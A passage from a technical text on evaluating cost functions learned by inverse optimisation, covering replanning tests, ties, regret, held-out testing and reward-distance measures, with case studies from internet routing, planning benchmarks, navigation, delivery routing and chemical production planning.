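|---|---|---|---|
| Every road 1 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 | Both routes are optimal, but both tie with others |
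| C→D and D→F 2, other roads 1 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | The planner returns both routes |
| A→C 2, other roads 1 | 2 and 3 | 4 and 3 | The planner returns only the route to D; the gap for F is 1 |
| Road lengths in km | 6 and 4 | 7 and 5 | The planner returns neither route; both gaps are 2 km |

The gap depends on the unit, so an observer who compares cost functions in different units might divide each gap by m. This ratio can still be misleading. With the road lengths, the gap for the trip to D is 50% of the cheapest route's cost. If the observer adds 100 to the cost of both roads out of A, the driver's choices stay the same, but the ratio falls to about 2%. It is safer to express all the costs in a unit with a known meaning, such as minutes or euros, and compare the gaps directly.

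### Why equal costs pass so easily

On the seven-road map, equal costs make every possible trip optimal. They would give a perfect cost match even if the driver tossed a coin at each junction, so a cost match on this map is not evidence that a driver has any preferences.

Checking for ties reveals the problem, because both of her routes tie with routes she didn't take. Running the planner also reveals it. If the planner chooses at random among the tied routes, it returns A→B→D half the time and A→C→E→F a third of the time, so it returns both in only one run out of six. Between opposite corners of the ten-by-ten grid, so many routes tie under equal costs that the planner would almost never return the observed one, even if its route had the same cost.

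A cost function with few distinct values tends to produce many ties between plans, and every tie makes a cost match easier. A fair comparison between simple and detailed costs therefore has to penalise ties with plans the agent never used.

### Six internet providers

Mahajan and colleagues made such a comparison in 2002. They had an advantage over someone who observes drivers, because common routing protocols do send packets along a path with the lowest total link weight.

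They inferred the weights in the backbones of six providers: Telstra in Australia, Ebone and Tiscali in Europe, and Sprint, Exodus and Abovenet in the United States. The backbones ranged from 80 routers and 147 links to 323 routers and 972 links. The observed paths came from traceroute, a tool that lists the routers a packet passes through. People can run it from hundreds of public servers. There were about 9,000 traces for Tiscali and 214,000 for Sprint.

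Some packets had taken detours, for instance because a link had failed, so Mahajan and colleagues used the slack method. They weighted each path by how often it appeared in the traces. They also allowed ties, because the traces might have missed some of the paths the routers used.

They compared the inferred weights with three simpler models. The first gives every link the same cost, so the lowest-cost path is the one with the fewest links, or hops. The second uses latency, which they estimated from the distance between the routers' cities. The third chooses the path with the lowest latency among those with the fewest hops.

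Their evaluation used three criteria. The first is the share of observed paths that have the lowest cost, with each path counted as often as it appeared. A few busy paths can dominate this figure, so the second criterion includes only the most common path between each pair of routers, the *dominant path*, and counts it once. Both criteria measure cost matches. The third also accounts for ties. A model *fully characterises* a pair of routers if the traces include every path to which the model gives the lowest cost, and partially characterises the pair if they include only some of those paths. Ties between observed paths are acceptable because routers can split traffic between paths of equal cost.

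| Criterion | Inferred weights | Simpler models |
|---|---|---|
| Observed paths with the lowest cost | 87–100% | 67–92% (hop count, the best of the three) |
| Dominant paths with the lowest cost | 76–98% | 49–82% (hop count, the best of the three) |
| Router pairs fully characterised | 84–99% | 47–81% (all three models) |
| Router pairs partially characterised | 1–3% | 4–20% (hop count) |

Each range covers the six providers. The ranges for hop count and the inferred weights overlap on the first two criteria, but hop count benefits from ties. These backbones have so many links that several paths often tie for the fewest hops, so all of them are cheapest by hop count. That is why it partially characterises up to a fifth of the pairs. When Mahajan and colleagues required the traces to include every cheapest path, no simpler model exceeded 81% for any provider, and the inferred weights never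 fell below 84%.

Full characterisation has its own weakness, since a router pair can pass even when its cheapest path is not the one packets usually take. For one provider, the inferred weights made only 76% of the dominant paths cheapest, yet they fully characterised at least 84% of its router pairs. Some pairs must have passed because their cheapest path appeared in the traces at least once, even though another path was more common. These mismatches may not be errors in the weights. Nine out of ten of the dominant paths they failed to fit had appeared five times or fewer, so the most common path in the traces may not have been the normal one.

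Mahajan and colleagues list three possible reasons why an observed path might cost more than the cheapest one: a temporary failure, a change in the network during the measurements, or a provider that doesn't route by lowest total weight. They had not yet separated these causes. Similarly, if a driver's observed plan costs much more than the cheapest one, the cause could be a road closure, a change in her preferences or a wrong assumption about how she chooses.

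The inferred weights also had an unfair advantage, because Mahajan and colleagues had fitted them to the same traces, while hop count has no parameters to fit. Still, a good fit was hard to achieve, since the 147 weights for Exodus had to account for routes between about 2,100 pairs of routers. Mahajan and colleagues also tested weights inferred from only part of the data, which is better evidence that the weights generalize.

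Even a perfect fit wouldn't prove that a provider uses weights like these. Mahajan and colleagues point out that weights may reproduce a network's paths even if the network routes its traffic by some other rule. Their method would still find those weights.

### LACFIP on four planning domains

Morales and colleagues also ran the replanning test on the costs that LACFIP learned for the ten-by-ten grid and three standard domains: Barman (a robot mixes cocktails), Openstacks (production scheduling) and Transport (trucks deliver packages). For each domain, they used a top-k planner to compute 100 plans for each of 50 tasks, then drew ten random sets of each size from these 5,000 plans.

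A plan passed if it achieved a cost match. As a baseline, Morales and colleagues gave every action a cost of 1. The table shows the average share of plans that passed in the 2024 preprint. As before, k is the number of alternatives per plan. A dash means LACFIP solved none of the sets in time.

| Domain | Plans per set | Every cost 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
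| Grid | 10 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Grid | 100 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Grid | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Barman | 10 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Barman | 100 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | – |
| Barman | 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | – |
| Openstacks | 10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.19 | – | – |
| Openstacks | 100 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Openstacks | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | – | – |
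| Transport | 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | – | – |
| Transport | 100 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Transport | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |

LACFIP scored higher than the baseline in 21 of the 33 comparisons in Morales and colleagues' table, the same in 5 and lower in 7. These results don't quite support their description of LACFIP as consistently better. The clearest gains are in small sets of plans from the grid and in Barman. With 1,000 plans from the grid, LACFIP did no better than equal costs at any value of k.

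The largest loss is in the grid with 100 plans, where LACFIP scored 0.26 with ten alternatives per plan and equal costs scored 0.46. This is odd because LACFIP maximises the number of optimal plans. Equal costs make 46% of the plans optimal against all their alternatives, and so at least 46% optimal against any ten. If the solver finished, LACFIP must have found costs that do at least as well against the ten listed alternatives. The planner confirmed only 26% of the plans as optimal, so at least another 20% must have been optimal against the listed alternatives but not against all of them.

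A short list can have this effect because LACFIP makes an observed route optimal partly by raising the cost of moves in the listed alternatives. Other observed routes may use the same moves and then have a higher total cost than unlisted routes. Equal costs avoid this because they make no part of the grid costlier than another. With 100 alternatives per plan the score rose to 0.35, and with 1,000 it reached 0.49, slightly above the baseline.

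These scores may come from very few sets. Their standard deviation is 0.00, whereas scores from ten random sets of 100 plans would normally differ by several percentage points. The argument about missing alternatives holds even for a single set, but the size of the loss might not be typical.

### When a perfect score is impossible

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that LACFIP learned bad costs, because the input plans were not all optimal. They came from the 100 plans the planner computed for each task, and many of these may have cost more than the cheapest one. In a set of 1,000 plans, each task contributes about 20, and a perfect score would require all 20 to tie for the lowest cost.

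The three-place map shows how such a sample limits the score. Suppose the observer's data contain both detours and both direct roads. With equal costs, only the direct roads are optimal, and the score is 0.50. Raising the cost of A→B to 2 makes the detour to B optimal as well, which raises the score to 0.75. No positive costs can score higher, because they cannot make both detours optimal.

On larger problems, an observer usually can't calculate the highest possible score but can put limits on it. Q, the number of plans that LACFIP counts as optimal, is an upper limit if the solver has found the true maximum for the listed alternatives. The number of plans that pass the replanning test is a lower limit, because the learned costs achieve it. If the two numbers are equal, no other costs would make more plans optimal. If Q is much higher, the observer should add alternatives before concluding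 that the plans conflict.

Morales and colleagues attribute the lower scores of larger plan sets to conflicts and redundant actions. In Barman, the score fell from 1.00 with 10 plans to 0.08 with 1,000, and considering more alternatives made no difference, as one would expect if the plans themselves caused the low score. But in the small grid sets, the score rose from 0.43 to 0.81 as k increased from 10 to 1,000, so missing alternatives had been part of the reason for the low scores there.

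### Strict fits in Barman and the grid

The perfect score in Barman with 10 plans is less impressive when ties count as failures. Morales and colleagues also ran LACFIP with this strict rule, and it scored 0.00 at every k they report, whether it learned the costs from scratch or started from the domain's original costs.

They don't explain the difference, but reordered plans are a likely cause. A robot that has to mix several cocktails can often carry out the same actions in more than one order, and those orders have the same total cost under any fixed action costs. If every observed plan has such a reordering among its alternatives, LACFIP can't make any plan strictly cheapest, so Q is zero. It then minimises the total cost with no constraints left to satisfy, and every action in the program gets a cost of 1. Anyone with the experiment's output could test this by checking whether the learned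 costs are all 1 and whether the tied plans contain the same actions.

The grid results fit this explanation, since changing the order of a route's turns changes its actions and can change its cost. With 10 plans and 1,000 alternatives each, LACFIP scored 0.80 under the strict rule, almost the same as its 0.81 under the weak rule, while the score for equal costs fell from 0.27 under the weak rule to 0.02 under the strict one. In these sets, LACFIP had learned something about the routes that equal costs could not express, which the strict score shows more clearly than the weak one.

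The strict scores for large sets are harder to interpret. With 1,000 plans from the grid, equal costs scored 0.15. If each plan had to cost less than every alternative, the score could not exceed 0.05, because the plans came from at most 50 tasks and only one plan per task can meet that condition. Morales and colleagues must have used a looser check. Perhaps a plan passed whenever the planner returned any of the observed plans for its task. Larger sets contain more plans for each task, so this would also explain why the score for equal costs rose from 0.02 with 10 plans to 0.04 with 100 and 0.15 with 1,000.

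None of these scores measures how far a failed plan is from optimal. With a score of 0.49, the remaining plans could be nearly optimal under the learned costs or far from it. The suboptimality gaps would distinguish these cases, and the planner has already computed the optimal plan costs needed to calculate them.

### Should learned costs resemble the original ones?

Researchers who test a learning method often generate the plans themselves, so they know the original model and can compare the learned one with it directly. *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms* (Stern, Lamanna and colleagues, 2025) lists how the developers of nine methods for learning action models evaluated them. Six used *syntactic similarity*, which measures how closely the learned model resembles the original. Only three measured how many problems a planner could solve with the learned model.

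Syntactic similarity usually means precision and recall. For the preconditions of an action, precision is the share of learned preconditions that are in the original model, and recall is the share of original preconditions that the method learned. In one of Stern and colleagues' examples, a truck unloads a package. The original action requires the truck to be at the location and the package to be in the truck, while the learned action requires both to be at the location. Precision and recall are both ½ for the preconditions and 1 for the effects. Despite these scores, the truck can now unload a package only where the package already is, so it can't deliver anything.

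Conversely, a learned action may have extra preconditions that are always true in practice, which lowers its precision but changes none of the plans.

Stern and colleagues credit Garrido and Gragera (2024), among others, with pointing out the limitations of syntactic similarity. Syntactic similarity scores require an original model, which is rarely available outside research, and assume that there is one best model, although several may fit the observations equally well or be interchangeable in practice. In *Envisioning a Domain Learning Track for the IPC*, Morales and colleagues cite the same paper and Behnke and Bercher (2024) for the criticism that these scores don't capture how the learned and original models are related in meaning.

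Most of this debate concerns preconditions and effects, but the criticism applies even more strongly to costs. In the earlier example of regret, which Mandi and colleagues try to reduce, doubling every cost changed no plan, but one wrong road cost made the planner choose the wrong route.

Stern and colleagues propose judging a model by its *predictive power* (how well it predicts which actions are possible and what they do) and its *problem-solving ability* (whether a planner can use it to find plans that work). These measures can disagree. A model with many specialised copies of each action may predict very well but give the planner so many options that it runs out of time. The choice of test cases also matters, because planning models often allow states that could never occur, such as two blocks each on top of the other, and errors in those states are harmless.

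The replanning test has similar weaknesses. Its result depends on the tasks in the record and, where there are ties, on the planner. It also can't detect cost errors that don't affect the observed choices. Under the strict fit for the seven-road map, D→F costs 2, but raising it to 50 would leave both of the driver's trips strictly cheapest. Such an error would matter if an app used the costs to predict whether she would rather take a train than drive from D to F. A direct comparison with her true costs would reveal it.

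We can compare costs directly without penalising differences that don't affect behaviour. On the seven-road map, the driver's choices depend on two combinations of costs: the cost of A→B→D minus that of A→C→D, and the cost of C→E→F minus that of C→D→F. Under the strict fit these are −1 and −2. Under equal costs both are zero, so the driver would be indifferent between all her routes. With road lengths as costs both are 2, which reverses her preferences. Doubling every cost would double both numbers but leave their signs and ratio unchanged, so comparing signs and ratios ignores the unit but still detects a change in the cost of D→F from 2 to 50. On a large planning task, however, finding all the combinations that matter may be impractical.

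When the true costs are available, regret is often easier to compute. The suboptimality gap evaluates the observed plan under the learned costs, whereas regret evaluates the plan that the planner returns under the true costs. Suppose the strict fit gives the driver's true costs and an observer uses the road lengths instead. The gap is 2 for each trip. The planner's route to D goes through C and has a true cost of 3 instead of 2, so the regret is 1. Its route to F goes through C and D and has a true cost of 5 instead of 3, so the regret is 2.

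Behnke and Bercher propose a track at the International Planning Competition in which learning algorithms would compete without human help, using inputs such as observed plans. If the track included action costs, the organisers could generate plans from hidden costs and score each entry by its regret. They would have to choose tasks on which giving every action the same cost scores badly, because otherwise an entry that learned nothing could still do well.

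## Testing the costs on tasks and conditions not observed

Suppose three separate roads join a driver's home to her office, and she always takes the first. Costs of (1, 2, 3) for the three roads explain her trips, and so do costs of (1, 3, 2). Both make the first road the unique lowest-cost route, so both pass the replanning test however many trips are observed. If the first road closes, planning with (1, 2, 3) predicts that she will take the second road, while planning with (1, 3, 2) predicts the third, so at least one prediction must be wrong.

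Her trips show that c₁ ≤ c₂ and c₁ ≤ c₃, but not how c₂ compares with c₃. A rule for choosing among the costs that fit can't provide that evidence. The strict cost function with the smallest total is (1, 2, 2), which sets c₂ equal to c₃, so the planner has to break a tie.

### Held-out trips, new goals and changed roads

The easiest test is to hold out some of the observed plans and check whether a planner using the learned costs returns them. This can reveal costs that fit details peculiar to particular trips. But every held-out trip in the commuter's record repeats the trips the observer trained on, so any costs that fit those trips will pass.

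A harder test uses starts and goals that don't occur in the training data. Suppose the observer of the seven-road map has seen only the trip A→C→E→F. That trip is strictly cheapest if C→D and D→F cost 2 and the other roads cost 1, but also if B→D and D→F cost 2 and the others cost 1. A planner going from A to D would travel through B under the first set of costs and through C under the second, so observing a trip from A to D would show which prediction is right.

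The hardest test changes the actions themselves. After a closure, the planner needs only the costs of the roads that remain, although the old trips may say little about them. A new road has no learned cost at all, unless the costs depend on features such as length and surface. A diversion, which changes where a road leads, can separate cost functions that agree on everything else, such as these two:

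| | A→B | B→D | A→C | C→D | C→E | E→F | D→F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost function X | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost function Y | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Y moves 3 units of cost from the roads out of C to the road into C. Under both functions, the two routes from A to D cost 4 and 6, and the three routes from A to F cost 8, 10 and 12. X and Y therefore give the same best routes for trips from A or C, whatever roads close. Suppose roadworks divert A→C so that it ends at D, and the driver minds the drive as much as before. The diverted road costs 2 under X and 5 under Y, while A→B→D costs 4 under both. So she should take the diverted road under X and go through B under Y.

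### Keeping copies of the training plans out of the test

A random split of the record will usually put copies of the same trip in both the training and held-out sets. Splitting by task is safer because it keeps all plans with the same start, goal and available actions together. Morales and colleagues generated 100 plans for each task, so with a random 80% used for training, every held-out plan would have about 80 training plans for the same task.

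Different tasks can also overlap. Mahajan and colleagues note that every part of a shortest path is itself a shortest path. An observer who has trained on A→C→E→F therefore learns nothing from testing a trip from C to F. The same is true of testing return trips, if each road costs the same in both directions, and of testing reordered copies of the training plans.

More generally, a held-out plan π is no test if every feasible cost function makes it optimal. To check this, the observer can take each alternative π′ and solve

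maximise c(π) − c(π′), subject to every training plan being optimal and the costs adding up to 1,

with no cost below zero. If the maximum is zero or less for every alternative, the training plans already imply that π is optimal. On a large task he can instead try a sample of feasible cost functions, since a single one that makes π suboptimal proves that the test could have failed. He should then report the score for these plans separately from the score for the implied ones.

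If an organisation revises its plans regularly, the observer should train on early plans and test on late ones. Much of Monday's plan may reappear in Thursday's, so the gap between the two sets should be at least as long as the period that a plan covers. If he wants to predict other drivers, he should hold out every plan from some of the drivers. He also needs separate data for any choice he makes by comparing scores, such as the size of a margin, or the test plans will in effect become training plans.

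*Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou, 2025) describes two ways to score held-out plans. If a researcher knows the true problem, he can use it to evaluate the learned model's decisions, as regret does. Otherwise, he can evaluate the agent's held-out decisions under the learned model, either by their suboptimality or by their distance from the nearest decision that is optimal under that model. Both options give the same distance if the true and learned problems each have a unique optimal solution.

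Suboptimality has no such guarantee. Suppose the commuter's true costs are (1, 2, 300), the observer has learned (1, 3, 2), and the first road closes. She takes the second road, which has a suboptimality gap of only 1 under the learned costs. The planner recommends the third road, and the regret is 298.

### Internet routes and planning benchmarks

Mahajan and colleagues inferred link weights for six internet providers and also tested how well the weights predicted routes not used to infer them. They had traces of packets sent from 616 public servers, called vantage points. In each test, they inferred weights from the traces of a random share of these servers, from 1% to 100%, and checked how many paths in the whole dataset had the lowest cost under those weights.

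For Exodus, weights inferred from 10% of the vantage points described the routes almost as well as weights inferred from all of them. The fit stopped improving once the training data covered about 50% of router pairs. For four other providers, the coverage needed for a good fit ranged from 40% to 80%. Telstra needed the most coverage, but its network is so simple that even 1% of the vantage points covered 75% of the pairs.

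However, the test set included the training paths. The full Exodus data covered 68% of router pairs, so at 50% coverage roughly three quarters of the test pairs had appeared in training. If every pair counted equally, a drop of two percentage points in the overall score could reflect a drop of about eight points on the new pairs. Many of the new paths may also have been parts of longer training paths. The result shows that much of the data was redundant, which is useful for planning measurements, but it is weak evidence about unfamiliar routes.

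Mahajan and colleagues warned that their inferred link weights might predict routes poorly during failures. When a link fails, packets move to other paths, whose ranking under those weights may be arbitrary. Coyle and colleagues later proposed judging inferred weights by how well they predict routes. They found the Rocketfuel method reasonably good on some networks but limited where its assumptions were wrong.

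Morales and colleagues say that models with learned costs can be used to solve new planning tasks in a way that matches the agent's preferences. Their 2024 preprint doesn't test this, because its experiments use the learned costs only on the tasks whose plans LACFIP learned from. One could test it on the same benchmark, for example by learning costs from the plans for 40 of the 50 tasks in each domain and using them to solve the other ten.

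LACFIP might do worse on such a test than on the original tasks. It leaves actions outside the observed plans and listed alternatives at the minimum cost of 1 and raises the costs of some others. In a new task, the planner could then choose actions that are low-cost only because there was no evidence about them. Starting from a prior estimate such as road lengths would reduce this problem, since actions without evidence would keep their prior costs.

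Researchers who learn what actions do, but not what they cost, have tested their models on new problems. In *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces alone*, Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2025) used larger problems than the ones they had learned from. But Stern and colleagues pointed out the same year that there is no standard test even for models of what actions do.

### Routes for drivers and parcels

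A navigation service constantly has to handle new destinations. In 2023, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* described rewards for a road network with 200 million states, each a road segment. The rewards depend on features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. Only the reward at the destination changes between trips, so the service can compute a reward for every road in advance and use an ordinary route search for any trip. A table of the best turn at every segment would need a separate copy for each destination, up to 200 million in all.

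The training data came from trips that people made with navigation switched on. For driving worldwide, the learned rewards gave these results:

| Method | Routes matched exactly | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted fastest route | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Fastest route with hand-designed penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| Learned rewards | 49.6% | 72.1% |

Overlap is the share of road segments in either the predicted or the actual route that appear in both. The increase from 42.8% to 49.6% is a relative improvement of 15.9%. For two-wheelers, which the study tested only in selected cities, the improvement was 24.1%.

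In a comparison of methods in selected cities, the form of the reward mattered more than the choice among the probabilistic methods. These methods all matched about 50% of driving routes with the richest form of reward, up from about 45% with a weighted sum of features. Maximum margin planning with the weighted-sum reward matched 42.4%, slightly less than the 42.7% for hand-designed penalties.

Which reward scored better also depended on the measure. With the study's own method, changing from the simple linear reward to a sparse linear one raised exact matches from 45.5% to 49.3%. But the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the routes people took, rose from 3.9 to 26.7. The sparse reward was better for predicting a single route but much worse for estimating how likely the others were. That matters less for a navigation app, which mainly needs the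 single route, than for a traffic forecaster, who also needs the probabilities.

Drivers using navigation often follow its suggestions, so some of the agreement may reflect earlier recommendations rather than their own preferences. To separate the two, the service could compare drivers who saw different suggestions for the same trip.

Delivery drivers must also choose the order of their stops. In 2021, Amazon released thousands of routes its drivers had taken and challenged researchers to predict the routes for new sets of deliveries. In *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023) learned the costs of moving between zones of a city by treating this as an inverse travelling salesperson problem, in which the driver visits every stop at the lowest total cost.

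Their method, like maximum margin planning, requires the observed route to have a lower cost than its alternatives by a margin. During training, it adds 1 to the cost of every connection that the driver used and subtracts 1 from every other connection. The result is another travelling salesperson problem, so the same solver works for both learning and prediction. With an approximate solver and part of the data, they could train a good model in a few minutes.

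The final model scored 0.0302 on Amazon's measure, where lower is better. This would have placed it second among the 48 models that reached the final round. For each new set of deliveries, the winning entry searched the old routes for similar ones and used them to constrain the order and grouping of the stops, instead of learning a fixed list of costs.

The score is evidence that learned costs can carry over to new deliveries, but it does not test them alone. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues also added penalties by hand to reproduce patterns they had found in the drivers' routes, and they could draw on other teams' published entries. The score also does not show that the costs would carry over to a new city, since a cost for moving between two particular zones gives no information about zones elsewhere.

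### Production plans at a chemical plant

Inverse optimisation has since been applied to problems with many more constraints than finding routes on a road map. In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied a Dow chemical plant that makes eight products in a fixed sequence. The planners decide how long to make each product before switching to the next. Dixit and colleagues had 70 of these plans, each covering 200 time periods. They trained on 50 and tested on the other 20, and repeated this with five random splits.

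They assumed that the planners minimise a weighted sum of seven terms: the cost of holding stock, four penalties for having too little or too much stock at the start or end of a production run, a penalty for irregular production cycles, and a penalty for gaps in production. They then learned the weights by minimising the plans' total suboptimality gap, using constraint generation to find alternative plans.

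On the test plans, a model with only holding costs predicted much lower stock levels than the planners kept. Adding the four stock penalties reduced the error, adding the other two terms reduced it further, and letting the weights vary over time and between products reduced it again.

These tests may be easier than they look. The planners carry out only the first few periods of a plan before revising it, so successive plans may overlap heavily, and a random split can put near-copies in both the training and test sets. Repeating the split five times doesn't fix this, because every split can have the same problem. Splitting by date would show how well the model predicts plans for new orders.

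Dixit and colleagues also derived eleven hypotheses from the weights and asked an expert planner about them. The planner confirmed nine. One of the two false hypotheses was that planners care more about stock levels at the end of a production run than at the start. The planner said the opposite was closer to the truth, because later revisions can still change the end of a run. The seven-term model produced this error even though it had predicted held-out plans better than the simpler models. When the weights could vary over time, the order reversed and matched the planner's answer.

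The other false hypothesis was that planners balance gaps in production against stock levels. The planner said that planners almost never choose to leave the plant idle. The model learned only a moderate penalty for gaps because the historical plans contained a few short ones, perhaps for reasons outside the model, and a very high penalty would have made those plans look far from optimal. This did little harm on similar plans, but if demand collapsed, the model might recommend stopping production when the planners would keep going.

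The weight on holding costs was zero. The planner explained that planners manage stock through target ranges and never calculate the cost of holding it. If storage became twice as expensive, the model would predict the same plans. The planners might lower their targets, but the 70 plans could not be used to estimate by how much.

### Measuring the distance between cost functions

A researcher who knows the true costs, or wants to compare two learned cost functions, can measure the difference between the functions directly instead of choosing test tasks. Two measures from reinforcement learning do this after removing differences that don't affect behaviour, such as a change of unit or the shift between X and Y.

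Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It begins by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[δR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − δR(S, A, S′)],

where δ is the discount factor, E denotes an average, and the states S and S′ and the action A are random. Potential shaping leaves this expression unchanged. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and defines the distance as

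√((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 if the adjusted rewards are perfectly correlated and 1 if they are perfectly opposed. Gleave and colleagues prove that it bounds the regret from optimising one reward when the other is correct, even if actions later have different outcomes. But computing the distance requires a reward for every combination of state, action and next state. For the diverted road, someone would have to specify the reward for driving A→C and arriving at D, because it can't be inferred from the observed trips.

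EPIC ignores where actions lead, so its distance can be above zero for two rewards that rank all policies the same way. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of measures that use the actual transitions. These measures remove the differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies, scale each reward to a standard size and calculate the distance between the results. The distance bounds the worst-case regret from above and below. If it is small, no choice that looks good under one reward can be very bad under the other, and if it is large, some such choice exists. However, a STARC distance applies only to the environment it was calculated for. X and Y would have a distance of zero on the original map and still rank policies differently after the diversion.

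A simple version of this idea works on the seven-road map. It uses the two combinations of costs that affect the driver's choices, one for the routes from A to D and one for the routes from C to F. For each cost function, these two numbers are the coordinates of a point, which is then scaled to a distance of 1 from the origin. The measure is half the distance between the points for two cost functions. The table compares several cost functions with the strict fit in which C→D and D→F cost 2 and the other roads cost 1.

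| Cost function | The two combinations | Distance from the strict fit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict fit with all costs doubled | −2, −4 | 0 |
| Strict fit with D→F raised to 50 | −1, −50 | 0.22 |
| Road lengths in km | 2, 2 | 0.99 |

The road lengths are almost as far away as possible because they reverse both preferences. Raising D→F to 50 changes none of the driver's best routes, but it changes how bad her other routes are. Under the strict fit, three trips to D through C waste 3 units in total, while one trip from C to F through D wastes 2. With D→F at 50, the three trips still waste 3 units, but the single trip wastes 50.

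### When a small error leads to high regret

A learned reward can be accurate on average and still lead to bad decisions. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) measure a learned reward's error as its average difference from the true reward over the data. They prove that, for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions for which a reward with an error that small can lead to high regret. The average gives little weight to actions that are rare in the data, so their learned costs can be very wrong, and a planner will favour any action whose learned cost is much too low.

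Suppose the commuter's true costs for the three roads are (1, 2, 50). A researcher who can measure costs directly has data on 1,000 trips, only one of which used the third road, and he learns the costs (1, 2, 0.5). The average error over those trips is 49.5/1,000, or about 0.05, but a planner using the learned costs recommends the third road every day. The regret is 49 per trip, the highest possible.

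The guarantee returns if the data cover every road well enough. Let each road account for at least a share p of the data, and let the average error be at most ε. If the planner chooses road j although road i is best, then ĉ(j) ≤ ĉ(i), so

c(j) − c(i) ≤ |c(j) − ĉ(j)| + |c(i) − ĉ(i)| ≤ ε/p.

In the example, p is 0.001 and the bound is 49.5. To guarantee a regret of at most 1, the average error would have to be 0.001 or less. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for sequences of decisions. Regret stays low if every action in every state has a positive probability in the data and the error is small enough compared with the lowest of these probabilities. In a large problem the lowest probability is tiny, so the condition is hard to meet. The common precaution of penalising the planner for departing from the behaviour in the data doesn't remove the problem in general.

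An agent who plans well makes coverage worse, because she avoids the costly actions that the observer most needs to know about. But her avoidance is also evidence. An observer who knows that the commuter prefers the first road would reject the costs (1, 2, 0.5), because they give the third road a lower cost than the first. He can't tell from that preference, though, which road she would take if the first one closed.

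A different guarantee applies if new tasks come from the same distribution as the observed ones. Kitaoka cites a 2026 result by Fatemi and colleagues, which assumes that each of the agent's decisions is the only optimal one and that the records contain no errors. The probability that the agent's decision on a new task is not optimal under the learned costs is then at most of order d/N, where d is the number of unknown costs and N the number of observed tasks. No bound that holds regardless of method can have a lower order. The bound limits how often the costs fail, but not how serious each failure is. If the first road closes on one day in a thousand, costs that are wrong on all of those days, and only those days, have a failure rate of just 0.1%.

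### Choosing the next task to observe

An observer who can influence the tasks should look for one on which costs that fit the observations predict different plans. For the commuter, more ordinary trips would not rule out any of these costs, but a trip on a day when the first road is closed would. If she then takes the second road, c₂ ≤ c₃, which rules out (1, 3, 2).

Suppose again that the observer has seen only the trip A→C→E→F on the seven-road map, and that every road costs 1 or 2. Of the 128 possible cost functions, 70 make that trip optimal. The remaining tasks differ greatly in how much they could help narrow down those 70.

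| Next task | Predictions of the 70 cost functions |
|---|---|
| A to E | Only one route exists |
| C to F | C→E→F is optimal under all 70 |
| A to D | 14 favour the route through B, 23 favour the route through C, and 33 give a tie |

If she drives to D through B, the observer can discard the 23 that favour C and keep the 47 found earlier. If she goes through C, he can discard 14 and keep 56. He could learn the same thing by closing C→E and watching her drive to F, because her two remaining routes would differ only in how they reach D.

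In a larger problem, the observer can't list every cost function, but he can compute a varied sample from the feasible cost set. He runs a planner on each candidate task with each sampled cost function, and chooses a task on which the plans differ. For any two plans π and π′, he can also find the highest and lowest values of the cost difference c(π) − c(π′) over the whole feasible set. If the highest is positive and the lowest is negative, the agent's choice between the plans will rule out some of the feasible cost functions, unless she is indifferent.

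A learner that can set the rewards for each task can use the binary search from repeated IRL. Someone watching a driver usually has to wait for roadworks instead, or ask her what she would do. He also has to allow for her mistakes, since one wrong turn on a carefully chosen trip could make him discard her true costs. Repeating the trip would reduce that risk.

The observer can also estimate how often each candidate task will arise in use and how much regret the wrong choice would cause, because disagreement alone does not make a task worth observing. A closure that happens every winter and could add an hour to the trip should be observed before a rare one that adds a minute. An app that will never have to plan around diversions can use either X or Y.
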